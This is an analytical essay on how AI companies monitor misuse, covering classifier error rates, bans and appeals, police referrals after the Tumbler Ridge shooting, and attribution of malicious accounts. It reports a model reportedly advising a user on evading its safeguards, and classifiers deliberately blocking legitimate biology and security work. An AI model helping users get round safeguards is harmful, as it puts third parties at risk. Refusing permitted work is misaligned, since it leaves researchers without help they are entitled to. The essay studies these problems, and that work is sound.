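Investigators usually have more to consider than a single flag. Bayes' rule has a second form that makes it easier to add evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears among malicious users than among harmless ones. In the example, the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95, which is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 105. Even odds would require a ratio of 9,999.

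Suppose that a flagged user has written "I am a security student". If 40 per cent of harmless flagged users say something like this and 30 per cent of malicious ones do, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and the odds that the user is malicious barely change, from 1:105 to 1:140. Anyone can make such a claim, so if a company began to accept it as an excuse, more criminals would use it. The ratio would then rise towards 1, at which point the claim would not be evidence either way. It might rise above 1, since a person with something to hide has more reason to explain. Proof of employment is better evidence of innocence to the extent that it is hard for a criminal to obtain, which is why some companies run verification programmes.

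The same test applies to signs that look incriminating. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often several models refused when asked to screen 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, a ratio of about 3.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so its behaviour did not help distinguish the two groups. These ratios describe sequences, not the people who submit them, but they give a sense of scale. If the odds that a user is malicious start at 1 to 9,999, a sign with a ratio of 3.9 raises them only to about 1 to 2,560.

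An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent signs, so three signs with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000. But signs of misuse are often not independent. A flag for the word "payload", a flag for the word "exploit" and a refusal by the model may all result from one request, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence against a student who made that request for legitimate reasons.

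### What 832 banned accounts can show

To calculate real likelihood ratios, a company would need to know how both malicious and harmless users behave. The most detailed published study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers only malicious users. The researchers analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the accounts it banned, chosen because investigators knew enough to classify what the users had done. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques.

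Most of this work was preparation. About 560 of the users had developed malicious software with Claude's help, while only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The median user had used 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero on one makes the whole score zero, which the researchers wanted to avoid. They imagine a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. This case deserves attention even though the user has no malicious intent. With invented scores of 0 for the user, 30 for the model's contribution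 and 25 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 55.

The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as its developers acknowledge. The total alone cannot show intent either, because a determined criminal who got little useful help might also score 55. An investigator could reasonably use the score to decide which case to open next, but a prosecutor could not cite it as evidence of a user's purpose.

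Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how attackers work, with more of them using the model inside networks they had already entered, but say better detection may also have contributed. The figures do not show how much each factor contributed, because a company that gets better at finding dangerous users will ban more of them even if their number stays the same. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to techniques associated with high risk scores, which could make a future sample look riskier for the same reason.

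Technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. After removing skill from the total, the researchers found a correlation of r = 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques was no better a predictor (r = 0.27). The operator behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk users had more than 30. Lateral movement was a better predictor, since the 54 users who attempted it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

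All these results describe people whom Anthropic had already caught, which can distort the correlation with skill. If the company notices unskilled users mainly when they do something alarming, the sample will make unskilled attackers look more dangerous than they generally are, and skill will seem to matter less than it does. The sample also contains no harmless accounts for comparison. About 67 per cent of the banned users had developed malicious software, but calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often honest users make requests that look the same.

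A sample of banned accounts also cannot show how many malicious users the company missed, or how many harmless ones it banned. The missed ones are especially hard to count. In the example of 1,000,000 accounts, the classifier misses five malicious accounts among the 989,906 it does not flag. An auditor who examined 10,000 of the unflagged accounts at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one. Companies therefore have to estimate what they miss in other ways, such as staging attacks on their own systems or following up reports from victims.

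### Published error rates

Companies publish a lot about their classifiers, but seldom the two rates that Bayes' rule requires. For example, OpenAI's 2024 EU report has a section on accuracy and "possible rate of error". It describes how OpenAI trains and checks its reviewers and reports a 42 per cent improvement in an internal score for its moderation software, but gives no rate of wrongful terminations.

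Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests to Claude Fable 5 that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says that it was much larger for this model than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It conceded that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how often the classifier catches malicious users in general.

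Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that covers all users. In more than 95 per cent of sessions, the safeguards never switched the user to an older, less capable model. Some users in the remaining sessions, fewer than 5 per cent, may have been malicious, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken switch. A switch also does much less harm than a ban, because the user still gets an answer from the older model.

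Another test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often the model's safeguards block harmless multiple-choice questions in each of several academic subject areas. Because every question was harmless, the test cannot supply the detection rate that Bayes' rule also requires. It warns that the classifier can be retuned without changing the model, so any such rate can soon be out of date.

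Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages for the next version. A probe screens all traffic, and a language model trained as a classifier examines whatever the probe flags as related to hacking. This system got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own test of harmful examples. It blocked significantly less defensive programming than the safeguards on Fable 5 had, but more than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Another language model decided which sessions counted as defensive, so an attacker's session could have been counted as defensive if the cover story was convincing.

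How reliable monitoring appears also depends on what a company counts as a mistake. Anthropic counts a blocked request as a "false positive" only if the classifier was not supposed to block it. A professional who tests a client's network with permission may ask for help with an exploit, which the classifier is supposed to block. Blocking that request is correct by Anthropic's definition, although the user is harmless. Anthropic itself says that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier could therefore label the content of every request correctly and still be wrong about most of the users.

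Independent researchers face similar measurement problems. The rates given earlier for how often models refused student defenders come from software that searches answers for phrases such as "I can't help". Campbell and colleagues checked 200 answers and found that the software agreed with human judges 80 per cent of the time and counted more refusals than the judges did. The researchers therefore treat their refusal rates as upper bounds.

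### Security researchers and biologists

False positives can interrupt legitimate work. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) described reports from security researchers whose work with Claude had suddenly stopped. One tried to resume several sessions of exploit development and got the same error each time. If the classifier had flagged anything earlier in a conversation as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and the researcher had to start again. Reading messages in context helps a company recognise a plan that unfolds slowly, but it also lets one mistake affect the rest of the conversation.

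The mistakes extend well beyond security work. SC Media reported complaints that the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7 flagged ordinary software development, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and cybersecurity teaching materials. Mike Loukides, a technology writer, had used Claude daily for a couple of months to summarise articles from about a dozen well-known websites when the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the task as possible cyber misuse. The notice he received described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning before releasing GPT-6 Astra, saying that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity. These accounts show that the errors happen, but not how often, because people whose work goes smoothly have no reason to report it.

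Biologists had a harder time with Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that legitimate research can involve the same dangerous material as an attack. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier switched about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Most of the people who benefited were asking about topics such as symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

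This reduction was possible because the original boundary was so wide. Further gains will be harder, since the requests still blocked are ones where an honest researcher and a weapons maker may need the same answer. Anthropic says its safeguards may block permitted work even for security professionals it has approved.

### Bans and appeals

A company can ban someone without knowing what they intended. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group of biology researchers who lost access in 2026. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to develop a dangerous pathogen, but it blocked them because they had reportedly evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Concealment is probably better evidence of intent than anything the researchers might have said about themselves, because most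 honest users don't bother with it. But a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has an ordinary reason to hide her location, so evading the geographic restrictions does not show that a user is developing a weapon.

Appeals are the main public evidence of wrongful bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 10.6 per cent of appeals succeeded, and the overturned bans equalled 0.4 per cent of all bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024, a success rate of about 4 per cent. The success rate may have risen because the company made more mistakes, became readier to correct them, or banned different kinds of users.

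These percentages don't measure the rate of wrongful bans. The totals include people who broke the terms of service or signed up from an unsupported country, as well as those who misused the model. Fraudsters with many disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, and honest users may switch to a competitor instead. If one in five wrongly banned users appealed and all of those appeals succeeded, the 42,000 overturned bans would imply 210,000 wrongful ones, or 1.8 per cent of the total. The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer who rereads the same transcript may repeat the original mistake. It could also be lower, if Anthropic restored some accounts out of leniency.

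## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

A company can restore an account it banned by mistake, but it is much harder to undo a police referral, in which the company chooses to give a user's details to law enforcement without being ordered to. A referral also requires the company to predict what the user will do offline, usually from the user's words alone, whereas a ban requires it to decide whether a conversation broke its rules.

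### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, and then herself.

OpenAI had examined her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, said that automated software detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because, according to the letter, it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

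She got around the ban by using a second account, although OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return. The company found this account only after her name became public and then passed it to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

OpenAI has confirmed all of this, but what happened inside the company in June 2025 is in dispute. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, describes lawsuits in which the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges in its own complaint that the company's leadership declined to do so. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses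 that no court has tested these claims. If they are true, people at OpenAI did see danger in what she wrote, and the central question is why the company overruled them.

Much of what the public knows about the conversations comes from press reports. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two articles in Mother Jones, one of which quotes several unnamed sources. They report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get round its safeguards. OpenAI fought to keep the logs sealed. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that they be released five days later, except for conversations that gave "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons.

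OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the logs selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) relays the company's count of ChatGPT's replies to her, which included more than 1,800 refusals and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. The count suggests that the model often did what OpenAI had trained it to do. It helps the company less on monitoring, because 1,800 refusals to one person form a pattern that a reviewer would want to see, even if a single refusal is weak evidence of intent. We can't tell from the total what OpenAI knew in June 2025, because she was still using ChatGPT that autumn and the count may include later replies.

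### From planning to risk

By the time O'Leary wrote to the minister, OpenAI had changed its criterion for a referral from credible and imminent planning to an imminent and credible risk. Reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criterion, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

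Reviewers can point to a target, means and timing in a transcript, so two reviewers who apply that test should usually agree. But a person can plan an attack without typing all three into a chatbot. Reviewers using the newer criterion can catch such a person, but they have to rely far more on judgement. When a case shows signs of potentially serious harm, OpenAI staff investigate it in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria, but the company's public description of the process doesn't include those criteria. It also omits how many conversations a reviewer reads in a day and how long each case takes, which matters because a judgement about a stranger's state of mind is less reliable if the reviewer had only a few minutes to make it.

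"Imminent" is hard to reconcile with the June 2025 account, since the attack came about eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would now refer that account, it must either interpret "imminent" loosely or see a sign of urgency that it earlier missed or discounted. It is unclear from the letter which of these is the case.

Hindsight makes the new criterion look better than the evidence supports, because OpenAI applied it to a case whose outcome it already knew. A fair test would apply it to every account the company banned for violent content in 2025, then count how many would have been referred to the police and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so part of the change may have come before the attack. The letter does not mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had already banned. If the new criteria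 were in use by January 2026, rechecking them might have led to a referral before the attack.

### Three users whom companies did report

In spring 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, reports that federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages in May. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning that went beyond vague venting. The man had set a deadline of the end of the month. According to AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), he also described where he would wait for her and how he would shoot her if she refused to take him back.

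Even so, the police checked the chats against other evidence before arresting him. They went to see the woman, who told them that he had been calling and texting her from a series of app-generated phone numbers and had sent her threats. She had kept screenshots, which detectives compared with the chat logs. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The court gave him eight years' probation but withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction.

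Of the public cases, this is the strongest one for referral. The man's conduct towards the woman supported what he had told ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not have that evidence. His guilty pleas establish that he stalked and threatened her, but because the police intervened, nobody can establish that he would have killed her.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays reporting by The San Francisco Standard on a second case. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. By early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

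He had named a target and a weapon, so a referral was easy to justify on the words alone, though the transcript could look the same whether he was joking or serious. The delay of more than three days is harder to understand if this was an emergency, but reviewers may have spent the time checking. Anthropic was also judging a threat against itself. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports that the company filed during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and Anthropic handed over identifying details even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible. A company may reasonably take fewer chances with its own employees' lives, but strangers threatened by its users may then get less protection than its staff.

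The third user was a 30-year-old woman in Florida. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that at 5:10 one morning in September she wrote to Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. About twenty hours later she wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted the police, who arrested her at home. She faces a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a diary. This account comes from an arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed it when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared in October.

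Even if her explanation is true, it doesn't settle whether she was dangerous, because people do write real plans in diaries. It matters more to the criminal charge, because someone who types a threatening sentence to a chatbot, unlike someone who sends it to a sheriff, may expect no human to read it. A court may therefore have to decide whether she threatened anybody.

Her messages would meet the older, stricter test because she named a target, said she had a weapon and implied that she would act soon. By contrast, OpenAI concluded in June 2025 that the future Tumbler Ridge shooter did not meet its threshold. A test based on explicit statements therefore makes a company more likely to report people who express anger openly than people who keep part of their plans to themselves. Four cases cannot show how often this happens, but they show why a literal reading of target, means and timing can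 both produce unnecessary reports and miss real threats.

### What 200 referrals cannot show

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, more than two a day. It said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement did not name the countries or agencies involved. It also omitted how many referrals concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, how many users or conversations they came from, and how the total compared with earlier quarters.

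Without those figures, the total could reflect either very good or very bad judgement. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row has 200 referrals, but the number of users who were really planning violence varies.

| Referrals | Referred users planning violence | Users planning violence whom the company missed | Share of referrals that were right | Share of planners referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
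| 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 1,620 | 90% | 10% |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 91% |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% | 10% |

To tell these rows apart, an outsider would need the number of mistaken referrals and at least an estimate of how many attackers the company missed. The number of flags would also help. If reviewers refer 200 of 400 people flagged for violence, the software is doing most of the selection, but if they refer 200 of 400,000, the outcome depends almost entirely on the reviewers' judgement and available time. A rise in referrals would be just as ambiguous, because a lower threshold or more customers could cause it.

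Arrests would be useful but imperfect evidence of whether reported users meant what they wrote. A user who was serious may avoid arrest because the police found nothing to charge, and the police may arrest someone who was only venting. If a police visit persuades someone to abandon a plan, there may be no crime to record.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so his detention began around 20 June, before the start of the quarter in question. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

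The officer in the Florida stalking case also received only the user's side of the conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, a reader may not be able to tell whether a description of a killing is an unprompted plan, an answer to the chatbot's question, or the next scene of a story the user was writing with the chatbot. The replies also show whether the chatbot encouraged the user, which is a central issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

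OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with relevant data and anonymised examples. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, and it will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

Anthropic has published less about its threshold. Its support pages, as Dellinger quotes them, allow disclosure without legal process when the company believes an emergency threatens imminent physical harm or death and prompt disclosure may avert it. Brinsa does not object to either of Anthropic's referrals, but points out that its policies do not specify who decides, how fast, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall just short.

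*AI Accomplices?*, a paper on this subject by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, the Chinese company Baidu and Meta disclose about their approach to violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it in November 2026. The paper relies on material the companies publish, including on their websites. This is a sensible place to start because users and legislators have little other information. Such material can show that a policy is missing, but not whether staff follow the policies that exist. A published threshold for reporting users to the police would also have little effect on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama when people run them privately.

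### The duty to warn

The plaintiffs have invoked no statute that required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. They rely mainly on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a psychologist at a university clinic that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the patient briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. The court held that therapists who determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this could require warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

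One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI owed a comparable duty because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist towards some people, including the shooter. OpenAI replied in a motion of 18 November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. In its later filing, it said the therapist's duty arises when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person".

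OpenAI is right about licences, but that does not settle the argument. The court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient and on the danger the therapist could foresee. A court could extend that reasoning to a company whose product holds intimate conversations with people in distress and whose staff sometimes read them. There are also good reasons not to. A therapist is trained to assess risk and has met the patient, often many times, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger, and the company has hundreds of millions of users. The requirement of an identifiable victim may be another obstacle, depending on what she had written by June 2025.

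The judges in the 1976 case disagreed about much of what is disputed now. Justice Stanley Mosk accepted liability because this psychologist had predicted violence, but he objected to holding therapists responsible for failing to predict it, since he thought such predictions unreliable. Under Mosk's view, the allegation about the two reviewers would be crucial, because if they did conclude that she was dangerous, the plaintiffs would not need to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. Justice William Clark dissented, warning that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back, and that more violence could result.

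The first seven families sued in April 2026, and thirty more suits followed on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of causing the thirty new suits by walking away from mediation. The province and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public spending, including on policing, health care and a replacement school. By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits.

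Sharma sets out the province's claims, several of which do not depend on *Tarasoff*. The province argues that OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. It also argues that the company aided and abetted the shooting, which would require much stronger proof of what OpenAI knew and intended. A third claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, companies may have to take their published promises more seriously, but they may also publish fewer of them, which would make referrals even harder for outsiders to judge.

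OpenAI first contested where the cases should be heard. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), it argued in September that they belonged in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the province's policing, mental health care and gun regulation are at issue. The families answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. OpenAI now also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. That defence bears directly on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter, but it seems less relevant to the claim about the decision not to call the police, because that claim concerns the company's silence towards the authorities.

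Even if the court recognises a duty, the plaintiffs must show that breaking it caused the deaths. They would need evidence of what Canadian police would have done with a report in the summer of 2025, and whether their response would still have made a difference the following February.

### Regulators in Canada

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating a different part of the case, namely how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether those responses could influence behaviour. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies, its practices and details of the shooter's interactions with its products. The office says OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI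 has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. The investigation could bring out records that matter to the lawsuits without deciding whether OpenAI should have made a referral.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to create what she called "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". Her wording concerns who answers for what an AI system does. A duty to report what a user writes would be a separate rule, and a legislature creating one would have to define the threshold for reporting, which companies now set themselves.

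### Where to set the threshold

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people can want very different thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that a referral would prevent it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a needless police visit. On these terms alone, a referral does more good than harm when:

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a referral has a 30 per cent chance of preventing it, a company should refer anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 0.3 per cent. It should do so even though about 300 people at that threshold would be harmless for every one who would attack. If a referral has only a 3 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises to about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones. Still,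 a very low threshold can be rational when an attack could kill eight people. This is the best argument for reporting more, and Tumbler Ridge is an example of the harm that can follow a missed case.

*C* is easy to underestimate. A needless visit may mean only an awkward conversation at the door, but for some people it means armed officers confronting them during a mental health crisis, an arrest, or weeks in jail before anyone examines the evidence properly. If the harm is 100 times worse than in the example, the threshold rises from 0.3 per cent to 25 per cent.

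The formula also leaves out harm to users whom nobody reports. People tell chatbots about rage, jealousy and violent fantasies, and most will never act on them. AppSo suggests that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves, which would hide the people who most need help. Clark made a similar objection in 1976, but the problem may be larger for chatbots because news of one arrest can reach millions of users. Some would stop confiding in anyone. Others might switch to a model on their own computer, where no reviewer would see a real plan. The size of this effect is unknown and hard to measure because it consists of conversations that never happen.

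A higher threshold for referrals would not restore the privacy users lose when companies scan their conversations, as supporters of more reporting can point out, but it would send fewer of those conversations to people who can arrest the user. Companies' incentives are also uneven, because they may face serious consequences for an attack they failed to report, while a user they reported wrongly may never learn enough to complain. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, companies will have a strong reason to report too many people. AppSo notes that US law permits voluntary disclosure in an emergency without setting detailed standards for it, so little outside supervision would correct that tendency.

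OpenAI reports threats to others but, according to AppSo, does not report users who talk only about harming themselves. This policy protects people who might otherwise stop asking for help, but the two risks can occur together. The Florida stalker wrote that he would kill himself after killing his former girlfriend.

Companies can also take less drastic steps than calling the police. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. In April the company announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify if the user may need support. These measures make most sense for the large group of users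 whose behavior is worrying but who are probably harmless. Notifying a parent or contact is risky when that person is a possible victim.

In the most serious cases, the evidence that could confirm a user's intent, such as threatening texts to a former partner or the purchase of a gun, is usually outside the chat, and often only the police can look for it. A company that waits for that evidence will seldom report anyone in time, so however it words its threshold, it has to refer some people about whom it is unsure. A low threshold is defensible only if the police treat the referral as a lead to check, as officers did in the Florida stalking case when they visited the woman and read her messages before making an arrest. Companies can make such checks easier by sending the chatbot's replies along with the user's words, and by telling the police when company staff doubt the threat.

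## How do AI companies link accounts to criminal groups and governments?

Local police can investigate in person when an AI company refers a user to them, but they can seldom do so when the user belongs to a fraud ring or an intelligence service in another country. The company's own investigators then have to work out who is behind the account. They publish some of their conclusions in threat reports, which OpenAI has issued since 2024 and Anthropic since 2025. As with network intrusions, investigators can usually group accounts from the evidence more easily than they can show who ordered the work.

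### What investigators have to go on

Network addresses and payment details are the most routine evidence. Twenty accounts that connect from one address and pay with one card are probably related. But the address may belong to a university or to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides its customers' locations, and the cardholder may be a reseller or a theft victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, describes an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had drafted a grant application on poxviruses. An investigator who assumed the account had one user would have combined all these customers' activity into one alarming profile.

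Stolen access is more deceptive because the account details point to the victim of the theft. Software connects to a model using a secret code called an API key, which identifies the customer the company should bill. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to break into the systems of European political organisations, and mixed this traffic with the key owners' own.

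Shared infrastructure can connect websites that look separate. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites' domains were registered from France within ten weeks, and the sites all used the same hosting setup. They had also published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Unrelated clients of a web host may share a setup, but they would be unlikely to publish such similar articles almost simultaneously.

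Users also paste in revealing material, such as a manager's instructions or a document with an official footer. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users had hidden their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude which Iranian institution they worked for and in what role. People share these details because they want useful answers and don't expect an investigator to read the chat. Some may exaggerate their importance, though, and a user who expects the chat to be read can name a false employer.

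The other major clue is generated text that appears elsewhere. In a case that OpenAI linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, one prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. Such matches leave little doubt that the text came from ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not confirm how it reached those accounts. The account owners may have worked for Rybar, taken money from it or copied comments they liked.

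### Three cases from one OpenAI report

In a February 2026 report, OpenAI judged that a small set of accounts "likely" originated in China, based largely on the users' language and working hours. The users had drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts, offering paid consultations with "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. They were also mostly active during mainland business hours.

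The hours are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia are in the same time zone as Beijing. They make an operator in Europe or America less likely, but the case for the mainland over Hong Kong depends on the use of Simplified Chinese characters. Those characters are not conclusive, because many people who grew up on the mainland work in Hong Kong, and an impostor can type in Simplified Chinese.

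OpenAI was more cautious about the accounts' purpose. It saw "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment", meaning an attempt to turn officials into sources, but acknowledged that some requests resembled ordinary recruitment. It could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails. The false corporate identity is the best evidence against an innocent explanation, although a fraudster could also use one. OpenAI did not accuse the Chinese government of running the accounts.

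The same report describes a romance scam whose purpose was much clearer. This network, separate from the one OpenAI traced with WhatsApp's help, tricked Indonesian men into paying for a fake dating service. OpenAI placed it "very likely" in Cambodia. A few users had described themselves as scam workers there, and one, asking for tax advice, gave "scammer" as an occupation. Someone who wants correct tax advice has little reason to invent such a job, though it could have been a joke. The network's daily reports are stronger evidence, since they listed each victim, the staff assigned and a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end.

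The same material is weak evidence of the operation's scale. It suggested that the scammers were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Staff who report to a demanding supervisor may inflate their figures. The material also did not identify the operation's owners. OpenAI noted that the activity matched public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations in Cambodia, but this does not establish who ran this one.

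The third case concerns an account that OpenAI "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". Readers cannot tell from this wording how the account relates to the individual, or whether the individual is an officer, a contractor or something else.

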